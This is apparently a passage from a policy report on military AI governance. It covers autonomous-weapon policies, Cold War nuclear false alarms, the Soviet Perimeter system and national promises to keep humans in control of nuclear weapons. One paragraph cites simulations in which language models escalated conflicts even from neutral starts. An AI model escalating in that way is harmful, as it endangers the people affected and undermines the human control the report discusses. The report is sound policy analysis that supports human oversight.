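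Each British defence organisation also names a senior officer who is accountable for AI ethics, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024). The minutes show that the ministry's outside advisers discussed whether its procedure for urgent purchases would need to change for AI. That worry is sensible, because the Pentagon's directive lets officials waive the senior review in an urgent case, and armed forces are most likely to buy barely tested software during a war.

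In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence scientists Boardman and McNeish consider human involvement throughout a system's life, not only at the moment of firing. An engineer who removes a confusing display may do more to prevent a mistaken strike than an operator who has three seconds to press a button. The danger is that a ministry could use the work of designers and testers to justify leaving the operator with less to decide.

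### French policy

France renounces fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepts partially autonomous ones under conditions. In 2019 the defence minister, Florence Parly, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond human control. Her ministry's ethics committee defined the two categories in an April 2021 opinion. A fully autonomous lethal weapon can change its own operating rules beyond the framework its commanders have set, and decide to attack without any human assessment of the situation. A partially autonomous one may identify and engage targets by itself, but only within the framework set by commanders.

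Before launch, the commander must set the mission's goals, the targets the weapon may attack, and limits on where and when it may operate. The weapon must not give itself a new mission without human approval. Developers must build it so that people can regain control of it or deactivate it, and must prevent it from learning to act outside the limits that testers approved. Its users need training in how it behaves.

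Like China's description of unacceptable weapons, the French renunciation covers machines that few commanders would want, because a weapon that rewrites its own orders is dangerous to its owner. The conditions France sets for other weapons are more useful, and China's description contains nothing comparable. But the renunciation and the conditions apply only to weapons, so they would give no guidance to a French officer who used a program like Lavender to choose a house to bomb.

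### NATO's principles

NATO's members adopted six principles of responsible use in their first AI strategy in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Much of the language comes from the principles the Pentagon had adopted the year before, including the requirement that commanders and developers exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care."

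Governability is the principle with the most practical requirements. Developers have to design a system for its intended functions and include ways to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate the system if it behaves in unintended ways. Reliability requires that a system have well-defined uses and be tested within them. A commander would therefore have a reason to refuse to use a tool on trucks in a city if it had been tested only on tanks in open country. The principles also include traceability, which negotiators removed from the Geneva text.

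The principles leave NATO bodies and national ministries to decide how to apply them. NATO does not appear to have published how it assessed its own version of Maven against the principles.

Three systems show where the policies differ:

| System | Britain | France | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that ranks targets for an officer | JSP 936 applies | The distinction between weapons does not apply | The six principles apply |
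| A drone that hunts one model of missile launcher in a fixed area | Acceptable if the human involvement suits the context | Partially autonomous, so acceptable under conditions | Acceptable with proper testing and a means of deactivation |
| A drone that changes its own target rules in flight, beyond what its commander set | Very hard to reconcile with the policy | Fully autonomous, so France renounces it | Very hard to reconcile with governability |

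None of the three requires a person to approve each strike by the second drone, so allies could operate it together with little legal difficulty, even if one of them insisted on a smaller area or a shorter flight.

### Whether voluntary rules work

Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary declarations to demonstrate. The American declaration gained 54 endorsers within 13 months of its first public version, whereas governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without settling whether an instrument will be binding. Voluntary texts also cover more kinds of software. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that international efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025, when no treaty was close.

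Some evidence also supports the argument from shared practice. Britain published ethical principles in 2022 and turned them into mandatory directions two years later. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) then reported publicly on how its organisations were carrying them out. A small country without specialists can copy such rules instead of inventing its own, and allies who use the same testing vocabulary can more easily trust one another's results. It is much less clear that the declaration or the summits caused any of this, since Britain's principles came before both and its ministry had its own reasons to want dependable software.

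The Minab school strike is a harder test of the declaration. The United States had endorsed its measure on training personnel to understand the limits of their software. Officials from the Pentagon's inquiry said that some staff relied on Maven for a check it was not making. If they are right, the training fell short of what the declaration asks for. Other endorsers had no procedure for raising this with Washington, and there is no sign that any of them tried.

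A binding rule would not necessarily have worked better, since the duty to take precautions already bound the United States. A treaty differs from a declaration mainly in that a state usually has to give formal notice to leave it, which has some downside for that state and warns others. The United States went from sponsoring the UN's first resolution on military AI to voting against the second in little more than a year, and it could let the declaration lapse without an announcement.

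Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the lack of checks than governments suggest. A state could publish how many AI systems it reviewed in a year, how many it rejected or sent back, and how many incidents it investigated, without revealing how the systems work. The 2023 declaration does not call for any of these figures. The best outside evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own AI principles came from Congress's auditors, who had the legal power to ask for documents.

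## What Cold War false alarms and the Soviet Perimeter system showed

Much of the argument for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons rests on four false alarms, in 1960, 1979, 1980 and 1983, when warning systems indicated a missile attack and officers decided there wasn't one. Declassified records of the three American incidents are fairly thorough, and less dramatic than the popular versions. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating after its leaders had died, which left much less to human judgement.

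### The moon over Thule, 1960

The US Air Force built a radar station at Thule, in Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. It began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later it detected the rising moon, and its signals set off the highest alarm level at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the radar pulses came back after 2.6 seconds and looked on the screens just like echoes from much nearer missiles.

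According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study, NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where the missiles would land followed it. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the radar's lower beam to its upper one, far longer than a missile would have needed. The study does not give a time for the staff's decision, so it is unclear whether they waited that long.

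In the popular version, the radar reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) repeats that figure but notes that accounts differ on whether the staff were calm or close to panic. Time described a "frantic flap" with bombers poised on runways. The Air Force study mentions neither the figure nor a panic. The study may present the Air Force too favorably, but a separate Time article also reported that the computers had predicted no impact points.

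The designers had planned for false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere but had not thought of the moon. A tracking radar that would have helped filter out false alarms was not yet in place, partly because money was short. Cars near the antennas, maintenance equipment and orbiting satellites later set off alarms too, and engineers fixed each problem after it appeared.

### Test data on the live display, 1979

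On 9 November 1979, a simulation got into the live system at NORAD, and screens there showed a mass attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on a top-secret memo in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm to President Carter. The display had shown more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, gives a total of 1,400 missiles of all kinds.

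Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some data directly from the satellites and radars as well as NORAD's processed version. Within 60 seconds they could see that the two didn't match. The sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, a conference of senior officers judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

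Ten fighters took off in the meantime, and so did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. Sources disagree about how far the nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. He was defending his own department, but his memo to the president was secret, so it seems the better evidence.

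Early press reports blamed an employee for loading a training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test software had reached the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his investigators could not reproduce the failure and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had once asked for a separate computer for testing but didn't get the money.

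### A failed chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. SAC's duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while a display at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

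*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report for the Senate, traced the fault to a 46-cent chip. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff had no screen showing what they were sending.

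All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. But the response took longer to stop. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. On 6 June engineers deliberately reproduced the fault, which sent the bomber crews to their aircraft again.

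Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because starting engines is a precaution and an attack would require many more steps. The congressional auditors at GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because bombers that take off can come back, but Soviet officers might have seen them and prepared their own attack. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction in 1980, a defence official could not rule it out.

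In the best-known story from these years, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, learned by telephone in the middle of the night that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was a minute away from calling the president when his aide called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates this to November 1979, as do many accounts, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the June alarm came at night and a chip turning zeros into twos could have produced the number 2,200.

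### Petrov's decision, 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported five incoming American missiles. Relations with Washington were very bad, and a secret American review later concluded that the United States might have put them "on a hair trigger" that year, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

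Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would use far more than five missiles. He later said he also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He decided within minutes. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

Petrov later said he had told his superiors that the alarm was false. The political scientist Nathan Orlando gives the popular version in the journal *Survival*, according to a summary by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI. In that version, Petrov did nothing, although procedure required him to report the warning to superiors who would almost certainly have ordered a launch. Any claim about what they would have done if he had not called the alarm false is a guess. The evidence is also weaker than for the American cases because it consists mainly of recollections published after the Soviet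 Union collapsed.

The American officers could compare NORAD's display with separate sensor data. Petrov had to decide before radars could confirm or rule out an attack, so he relied on the assumption that the United States would start a war with many missiles. The assumption was sensible, but an enemy trying to kill the Soviet leaders or blind their radars might have begun with only a few.

### How often an alarm would be real

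Part of the reason for doubting any such alarm is that a surprise attack is very unlikely on a given day. Suppose, hypothetically, that the daily chance of a real attack is one in a million. A warning system detects 99.9 percent of attacks, and its chance of raising a false alarm is one in 10,000 each day. Over a million days it would be expected to raise about one true alarm and 100 false ones. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

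(0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

A system could therefore detect 99.9 percent of attacks and still be wrong 99 percent of the time when it raised an alarm. The table shows what happens if one thing about this hypothetical system changes:

| Change | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| It detects every attack | 1% |
| False alarms fall to one in 100,000 days | 9% |
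| False alarms fall to one in a million days | 50% |
| Two fully independent systems must both report an attack | 99% |
| Two systems must agree, but a shared fault sets off both once in 100,000 days | 9% |
| A crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in 10,000 | 50% |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases how far officers can trust an alarm, while better detection adds almost nothing because the system already misses very few attacks. Requiring a second, independent source helps most, but most of that benefit disappears if the two sources share a fault, as they could if software merged their data first.

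The same alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, so officers would be right to take it more seriously, but they would also find a false alarm harder to dismiss. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension, according to the National Security Archive.

The real system raised false alarms much more often than the hypothetical one. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. Four of these detections led to a higher-level conference with more senior people. One was a real Soviet training launch, and the other three came from false data, a rate of about one false alarm every six months. If the daily chance of attack were one in a million, about one in 5,500 alarms from a system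 with that false-alarm rate would be real.

A false alarm can leave officials only minutes to respond. In one of the three, on 3 October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call at four in the morning and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

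### What a learned classifier could change

In 1980, American warning satellites compared the heat of a possible launch with that of earlier Soviet missiles, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere looked similar. A less sensitive system might miss a launch, while a more sensitive one would overwhelm the staff with irrelevant detections. Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem".

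A classifier trained on past detections might balance false alarms against missed attacks better, because it could use more features of each signal. Its developers would have plenty of harmless events to train it on, but nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so they would have to use test launches, space launches and simulations as substitutes.

It would also be very hard to show that such a model raised few enough false alarms. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one per 10,000 days, testers would need about 30,000 days (82 years) without a false alarm. They could save time by replaying old sensor recordings, but those contain only what has already happened. Recordings made before October 1960 would not have shown what the moon looked like to the Thule radar.

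The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 came from errors in the computers and communications equipment that displayed and relayed sensor results. The sensor readings were correct both times, so better classification would not have prevented either alarm.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter largely because its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them and destroy their central command before anyone could order retaliation. The National Security Archive describes the system as semi-automatic, drawing on David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history of the late Cold War arms race.

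In Hoffman's account, senior leaders had to activate Perimeter, presumably in a crisis. The system also had to have lost contact with the political and military leadership, and its sensors had to have detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, reportedly from signs such as light, ground shock and radiation. A small crew deep in an underground bunker could then launch special rockets. These carried radio transmitters instead of warheads, and in flight they would send launch orders to the nuclear missiles in their silos.

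A human was therefore in the loop, but had much less information than the American officers in 1980. Those officers could telephone NORAD and check a second set of data, whereas Perimeter's crew would act only if there was nobody left to call. The crew could refuse to launch, but had little basis for deciding whether the instruments were wrong. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to a few people "with so much automation".

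Perimeter was safer in one respect than its nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests. It required explosions rather than a warning of attack, so sunlight on clouds or a simulated attack on a screen would not have been enough to trigger it.

The National Security Archive thinks Perimeter may have been operational as late as the early 1990s. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said it still existed and was on duty. Little else is public about its current state. Russia has not released records showing whether it has changed the conditions or still leaves the last step to a crew.

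### Whether retaliation should be automatic

The main argument for automatic retaliation is that an enemy has no reason to kill a country's leaders in the hope of escaping punishment if the country's missiles will launch anyway. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed an American version in 2019, in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, and again in 2024. They argued that faster and stealthier weapons leave a president too little time to decide, and that the United States might need an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. Orlando puts the shortest decision time at three minutes, according to RTVI.

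Automatic retaliation might also make a leader more patient, because a president who knows that the missiles will launch even if he dies has less reason to launch them on an ambiguous warning. People can also fail. Hart and Goldwater praised the officers of June 1980 but asked whether they could have handled a real attack if it had come while they were still looking for the fault that had produced the stray data.

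The argument that automation deters an attack by making retaliation certain is weaker for the United States than it was for the Soviet Union. American submarines would probably survive a first strike, so an enemy already has to expect retaliation. A system meant only to cover the loss of the president could pass launch authority to other people instead of to software.

Speed creates a more serious problem, because a system designed to respond before the warheads land has to act on warning data, which was false in 1979, 1980 and 1983. In 1979 the officers' conference took nearly six minutes to reach a firm conclusion, twice the time Orlando expects leaders to have. Engineers could program a computer to compare the display with the sensors, as the officers did, but a person can sometimes notice that something is wrong without having been told what to look for. NORAD added software to check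 its outgoing messages only because the 1980 alarms had shown that this check was missing.

The reactions in 1979 and 1980 were also reversible. Crews shut down their engines and the fighters landed, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Waiting for explosions, as Perimeter did, avoids reacting to most false warnings. But a nuclear accident or a terrorist's bomb in the capital could also cause an explosion and cut off the leaders, without showing whom to retaliate against.

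Orlando concludes that AI may help with intelligence and analysis but should not decide on a launch. He argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, and cites simulations in which language models escalated even from neutral starting points. Those simulations tested earlier models in simulated diplomacy, so they are limited evidence about a system with fixed launch conditions. He also concedes that attackers may hold back if they merely suspect that retaliation is automatic. A government could then gain some of the deterrent effect without building such a system, though it might also frighten a rival into building one.

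Leaders of neighbouring states such as India and Pakistan would have much less warning than an American president. This strengthens the case for automation, but it also leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false.

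## Promises by nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly promised human control over nuclear weapons or endorsed the idea. None has done so in a treaty, and the promises differ in scope. The narrowest covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the broadest also cover every critical step that informs the decision or carries it out.

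The idea of such a promise entered American policy in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast transcript, Chris McGuire, then a White House official, recalls suggesting such a statement that year. He says defence officials found it odd and asked why anyone would do otherwise. In his account, it got into the Pentagon's nuclear review almost because they had more important matters to deal with.

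Britain published the first such promise in June 2022. It undertook to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI in its strategic systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In August, Britain, France and the United States made a joint promise in a paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The 1968 treaty recognises these three countries, Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* made a similar promise in October. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a shorter version in November 2024, and Congress included another version in the defence act for fiscal 2025.

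### Four texts side by side

| Text | Operative words | Steps that inform the decision | The decision | Steps that carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, French and US paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" need a human "in the loop" | Covered | Assumes the president decides | Covered |
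| Biden–Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Not covered | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Not covered | Assumes the president decides | Covered |

The biggest difference between the promises is the word "informing", which appears in both 2022 texts. It means they require a human in the critical parts of detecting a possible launch, judging whether it is real and preparing the president's options. Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

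The 2022 texts also differ in which decisions they cover. The posture review applies to decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use, so a human has to be involved in stopping an attack as well as starting one. The joint paper refers to any sovereign decision concerning nuclear use, which seems to include a decision not to launch. Neither sentence mentions AI, so both would apply to a simple timer as much as to a language model.

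In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the US Congress listed three safeguards that AI should not compromise: the functioning of weapons systems, the validation of communications from command authorities, and positive human action to carry out the president's decisions. The second is a useful addition because software that accepted a forged launch order could start a war without making any decision about it. None of the three covers the information that reaches the president, since they all concern the weapons or the orders sent to them.

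Congress also expressed the opinion that AI could strengthen the security of early-warning networks. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, describes this as allowing AI in early-warning capabilities. The section's wording is narrower. It refers to protecting warning networks from threats such as hackers, not to letting software judge whether an attack is under way, though the section does not forbid that use.

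None of the four texts bans AI from nuclear command. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve warning and detection. He would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, which matches the Biden–Xi sentence. The posture review is stricter because it allows AI in the warning system but also requires a human there.

### An AI-written threat assessment

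Suppose that infrared satellites detect heat from what could be three missile launches during a crisis. A language model combines this data with radar readings, reports on submarine movements and intercepted messages. It mistakenly concludes, with 85 percent confidence, that a limited attack is under way, and writes a one-page assessment giving 14 minutes until the first warhead lands. An officer reads the page to the president, who orders a strike. Other officers authenticate the order and crews launch their missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns of this kind of failure, in which a warning system draws false conclusions "that appear accurate".

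Nobody broke the promise in the Biden–Xi sentence, because a human made the decision. Section 1638 leads to nearly the same result, because humans carried out every step of the order and software neither validated it nor changed how the missiles worked. A lawyer could argue that a false assessment compromises "the integrity of nuclear safeguards" more generally, but the section's list does not include assessments.

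The posture review covers the page, which was plainly critical to informing the president. It is less clear whether the officer who read it aloud was "in the loop". The Pentagon's 2012 definition of the phrase doesn't help, because it concerns operators who select and authorise targets. The United States kept its promise if the officer only had to pass the page on. If he had to judge whether the page was right, he needed the sensor data and enough time to examine it, as the officers who caught the 1979 false alarm had. The joint paper fits this stricter reading better, because someone who only reads a page aloud is involved but has no control.

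The word "critical" creates another loophole. If two analysts had also briefed the president, the Pentagon could call the model's page a supplement and not require a human to check it, even if the page had influenced the analysts.

A similar problem arises if software prepares the president's options. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that leaders with little time could receive a list of countermoves devised by algorithms (Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A president who chooses from that list satisfies the Biden–Xi sentence, but the 2022 texts would also require a human role in preparing the options.

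Even the broad wording of these promises doesn't cover AI outside nuclear command. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats the effect of such AI on a country's ability to strike back after an attack as a separate risk. If software helped one navy track another's missile submarines, the other country might feel pressure to launch early, even though humans would still make every decision.

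### The nuclear sentence in the Political Declaration

The United States first tried to spread the broad wording through its Political Declaration on military AI. The February 2023 draft called on governments to maintain human control over the actions that inform and execute nuclear decisions. Kimball shows that this sentence repeated the British, French and American paper almost word for word. The November version left the sentence out without replacing it.

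The US government does not seem to have explained the change publicly. One plausible reason is that it wanted as many endorsers as possible, and most of them have no nuclear weapons. A government can endorse the final declaration without promising anything about nuclear launch.

The sentence appeared again in September 2024 in the Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, which Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed. China did not endorse it, although Xi accepted the narrower wording two months later. This suggests that China was willing to make a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons but not about the steps around it. The evidence is weak, though, because the Blueprint covered many other subjects, and China might have objected to some of those instead.

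### What the other nuclear powers have promised

In a November 2025 arms-control white paper, China called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. This covers more weapons than the Biden–Xi sentence, but a leader can take responsibility for a launch after letting software do nearly all the work that led to it.

Russia was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to make such a promise. In a comment to the UN in December 2024, it accepted human control of weapons that use AI as an important constraint, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Its national report for the 2026 NPT review conference went further, stating that Russia ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons",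 according to the Arms Control Association's translation. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the report, describes the statement as encouraging and apparently the first of its kind from Russia. However, a "decisive role" in a whole field does not require a human at any particular step. Perimeter could meet this standard because a crew takes the last step.

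India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" might cover moving weapons or raising alert levels as well as using them. Pakistan told the UN that it supports meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul text, so it has accepted broader wording than India.

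The Arms Control Association lists no promise from Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it can hardly explain publicly how it would control them. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. That may mean that officers would follow a plan made in advance, not that a computer would launch the missiles. In either case, North Korea has not promised that a leader would make the decision at the time.

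### American policy under Trump

The Trump administration reaffirmed the American promise in its national report to the NPT conference in May 2026, which commits it to keeping a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". American diplomats held a voluntary side event to discuss the report, according to a US government statement.

The new version omits "all actions critical to". Officials could now argue that one human somewhere in the warning chain is enough, because the text no longer says "all actions". But they can no longer exclude a step by calling it minor, because the word "critical" is gone too. Nobody outside the government can tell whether the drafters intended either change or were only shortening the sentence.

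The promise may soon matter more in practice. Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command, who told Congress in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse vast streams of data. He did not say how much of that work concerned warning or nuclear planning. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), thought that nuclear uses were a lower priority than intelligence analysis, ordinary war planning and office work. As an example of progress, they cited the use of AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, which is much easier to reconcile with the promise than a model that assesses attacks.

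A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey and several House members would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but it did not become law. A spending ban would bind officials more firmly than section 1638 does, because they could break the law by paying for a forbidden system. Guerra, in *Modernizing Arms Control*, also argued for a statute requiring human-in-the-loop oversight.

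No later statute seems to have gone further. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117* covers AI research at the agency that maintains American warheads, not launch decisions.

### Talks among the five recognised powers

The NPT review conference of April and May 2026 looked like a chance to combine the national promises. According to SpaceWar, some governments wanted all sides to keep human control over nuclear weapons. With Russia's report, each of the five recognised powers had made some statement to that effect. But the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed text, largely because of a dispute between Iran and the United States. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the five had also worked together to remove specific commitments on reducing the number and role of their weapons.

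The failure also prevented a modest check on the promises. The final draft would have scheduled structured discussions of the five powers' national reports at the next review conference, in 2031. Other governments could have used them to ask the United States why it had changed its wording, or Russia what a "decisive role" means.

The five also meet separately in what diplomats call the P5 process. Documents collected by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) show that they met in Geneva in July 2024 and have had a "candid discussion" of their nuclear doctrines. In December 2024, experts from the five countries discussed AI at an unofficial meeting described in the Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface*.

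Official talks on AI face more resistance. A senior American official called bringing arms-control talks to the five nuclear-weapon states the "next logical, natural step", according to a February report carried by SpaceWar. At the NPT conference, China's delegate dismissed the American proposal as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. In its report, Russia rules out new risk-reduction measures through the group in present conditions. The five states consulted in the autumn, according to a 1 November headline in Arms Control Today, but there is no public sign that they agreed on anything about AI.

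### The US–China dialogue

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments agreed to continue talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Public descriptions of the agenda do not mention nuclear command, and there is no clear sign that the two leaders repeated the 2024 statement on human control.

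Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the channel to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into websites or accidentally shutting down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. This would help because officers who found a stray American agent in a Chinese warning network might take it for the start of an attack. But the channel would not limit what either country puts in its own warning system.

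The governments planned another round of talks for November, and no outcome was public by early December. McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship allows.

### Whether the promise costs anything

A promise is easy to make when nobody wants to do what it forbids. In 2021, some defence officials wondered why anyone would let AI decide on nuclear use, so they gave up nothing by agreeing not to allow it.

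Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*, an opinion article, says the Biden–Xi statement on human control took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. This is good evidence that agreeing to the statement was diplomatically difficult for China, but it does not show that keeping the promise will ever be difficult.

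Even the narrow promise would matter if a government wanted automatic retaliation of the kind Lowther and McGiffin propose. A president who built such a system would have to abandon the promise or claim that he had already made the decision when he approved the plan. He could make that claim because the Biden–Xi sentence does not specify when the human has to decide.

The broad wording is more demanding because human checks take time. In the worst case, a check as long as the one in November 1979 could use up more than half of the president's time to decide. The Pentagon maintains in the posture review that American forces can withstand an initial attack and that there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If that is right, the United States has time for the checks and little reason to let software replace them. A country that expects to lose its missiles in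 a first strike would find the checks harder to accept.

Supporters value the promise mainly as a baseline for further agreements. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House under Biden, "wouldn't call it an agreement", but considers it a win that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than elsewhere in either field.

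The United States, Britain and France made their promises in 2022, followed by China in 2024 and India and Russia in 2026. The Trump administration kept the American promise, though it could easily have dropped it. But the newer statements are mostly narrower or vaguer than those of 2022, and two years after Biden and Xi met, their governments have not publicly agreed on a definition or a procedure.

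### Whether anyone could check it

Satellites can count missile launchers, which is partly why Kimball proposes freezing their number, but they can't show whether an officer questioned a model's assessment. An inspector inside a command post might see officers perform a careful check that they would skip in a crisis. Governments also have good reason to keep inspectors out, because details of their warning software would help an enemy deceive it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* accepts that countries may have no way to verify that other countries keep humans in control, and proposes a framework for assessing the risks.

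A state has less reason to secretly break a promise to keep humans in control than to secretly exceed a limit on missiles. Hidden missiles could give it an advantage in war, but secret automatic retaliation would not deter an enemy who didn't know about it. A gradual, unplanned breach seems more likely. A command might formally keep a human at every step but give that person more assessments to review in less time, until they approved every one. Foreign governments would have almost no chance of detecting this, and the command itself might not notice.

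Several proposals would make parts of the promise easier to check. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published theirs in September in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the United States and China can't use the same words for different levels of automation. He would also ban AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command. Neither government has endorsed these ideas.

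Kimball would require "firebreaks" that stop software from taking any action leading to nuclear use without human approval, such as keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch systems. He would also ban AI software from choosing targets for nuclear war plans. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), he also calls for independent audits and regular reports by military officials. In February the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (2026) and four other policy networks urged the five recognised nuclear powers to act together on "fail-safe" measures, meant to prevent accidental or mistaken nuclear use.

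| Proposal | What it could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of human control | Whether two governments have promised the same thing | Whether either keeps the promise |
| Physical separation of warning software from launch systems | That the software cannot send a launch order through a known connection | A hidden connection, or a false assessment that persuades the president |
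| Regular reports | Which tasks a government admits giving to AI, and with what safeguards | Anything it leaves out |
| Independent audits | Whether staff follow the safeguards | Anything the auditors are not allowed to see |

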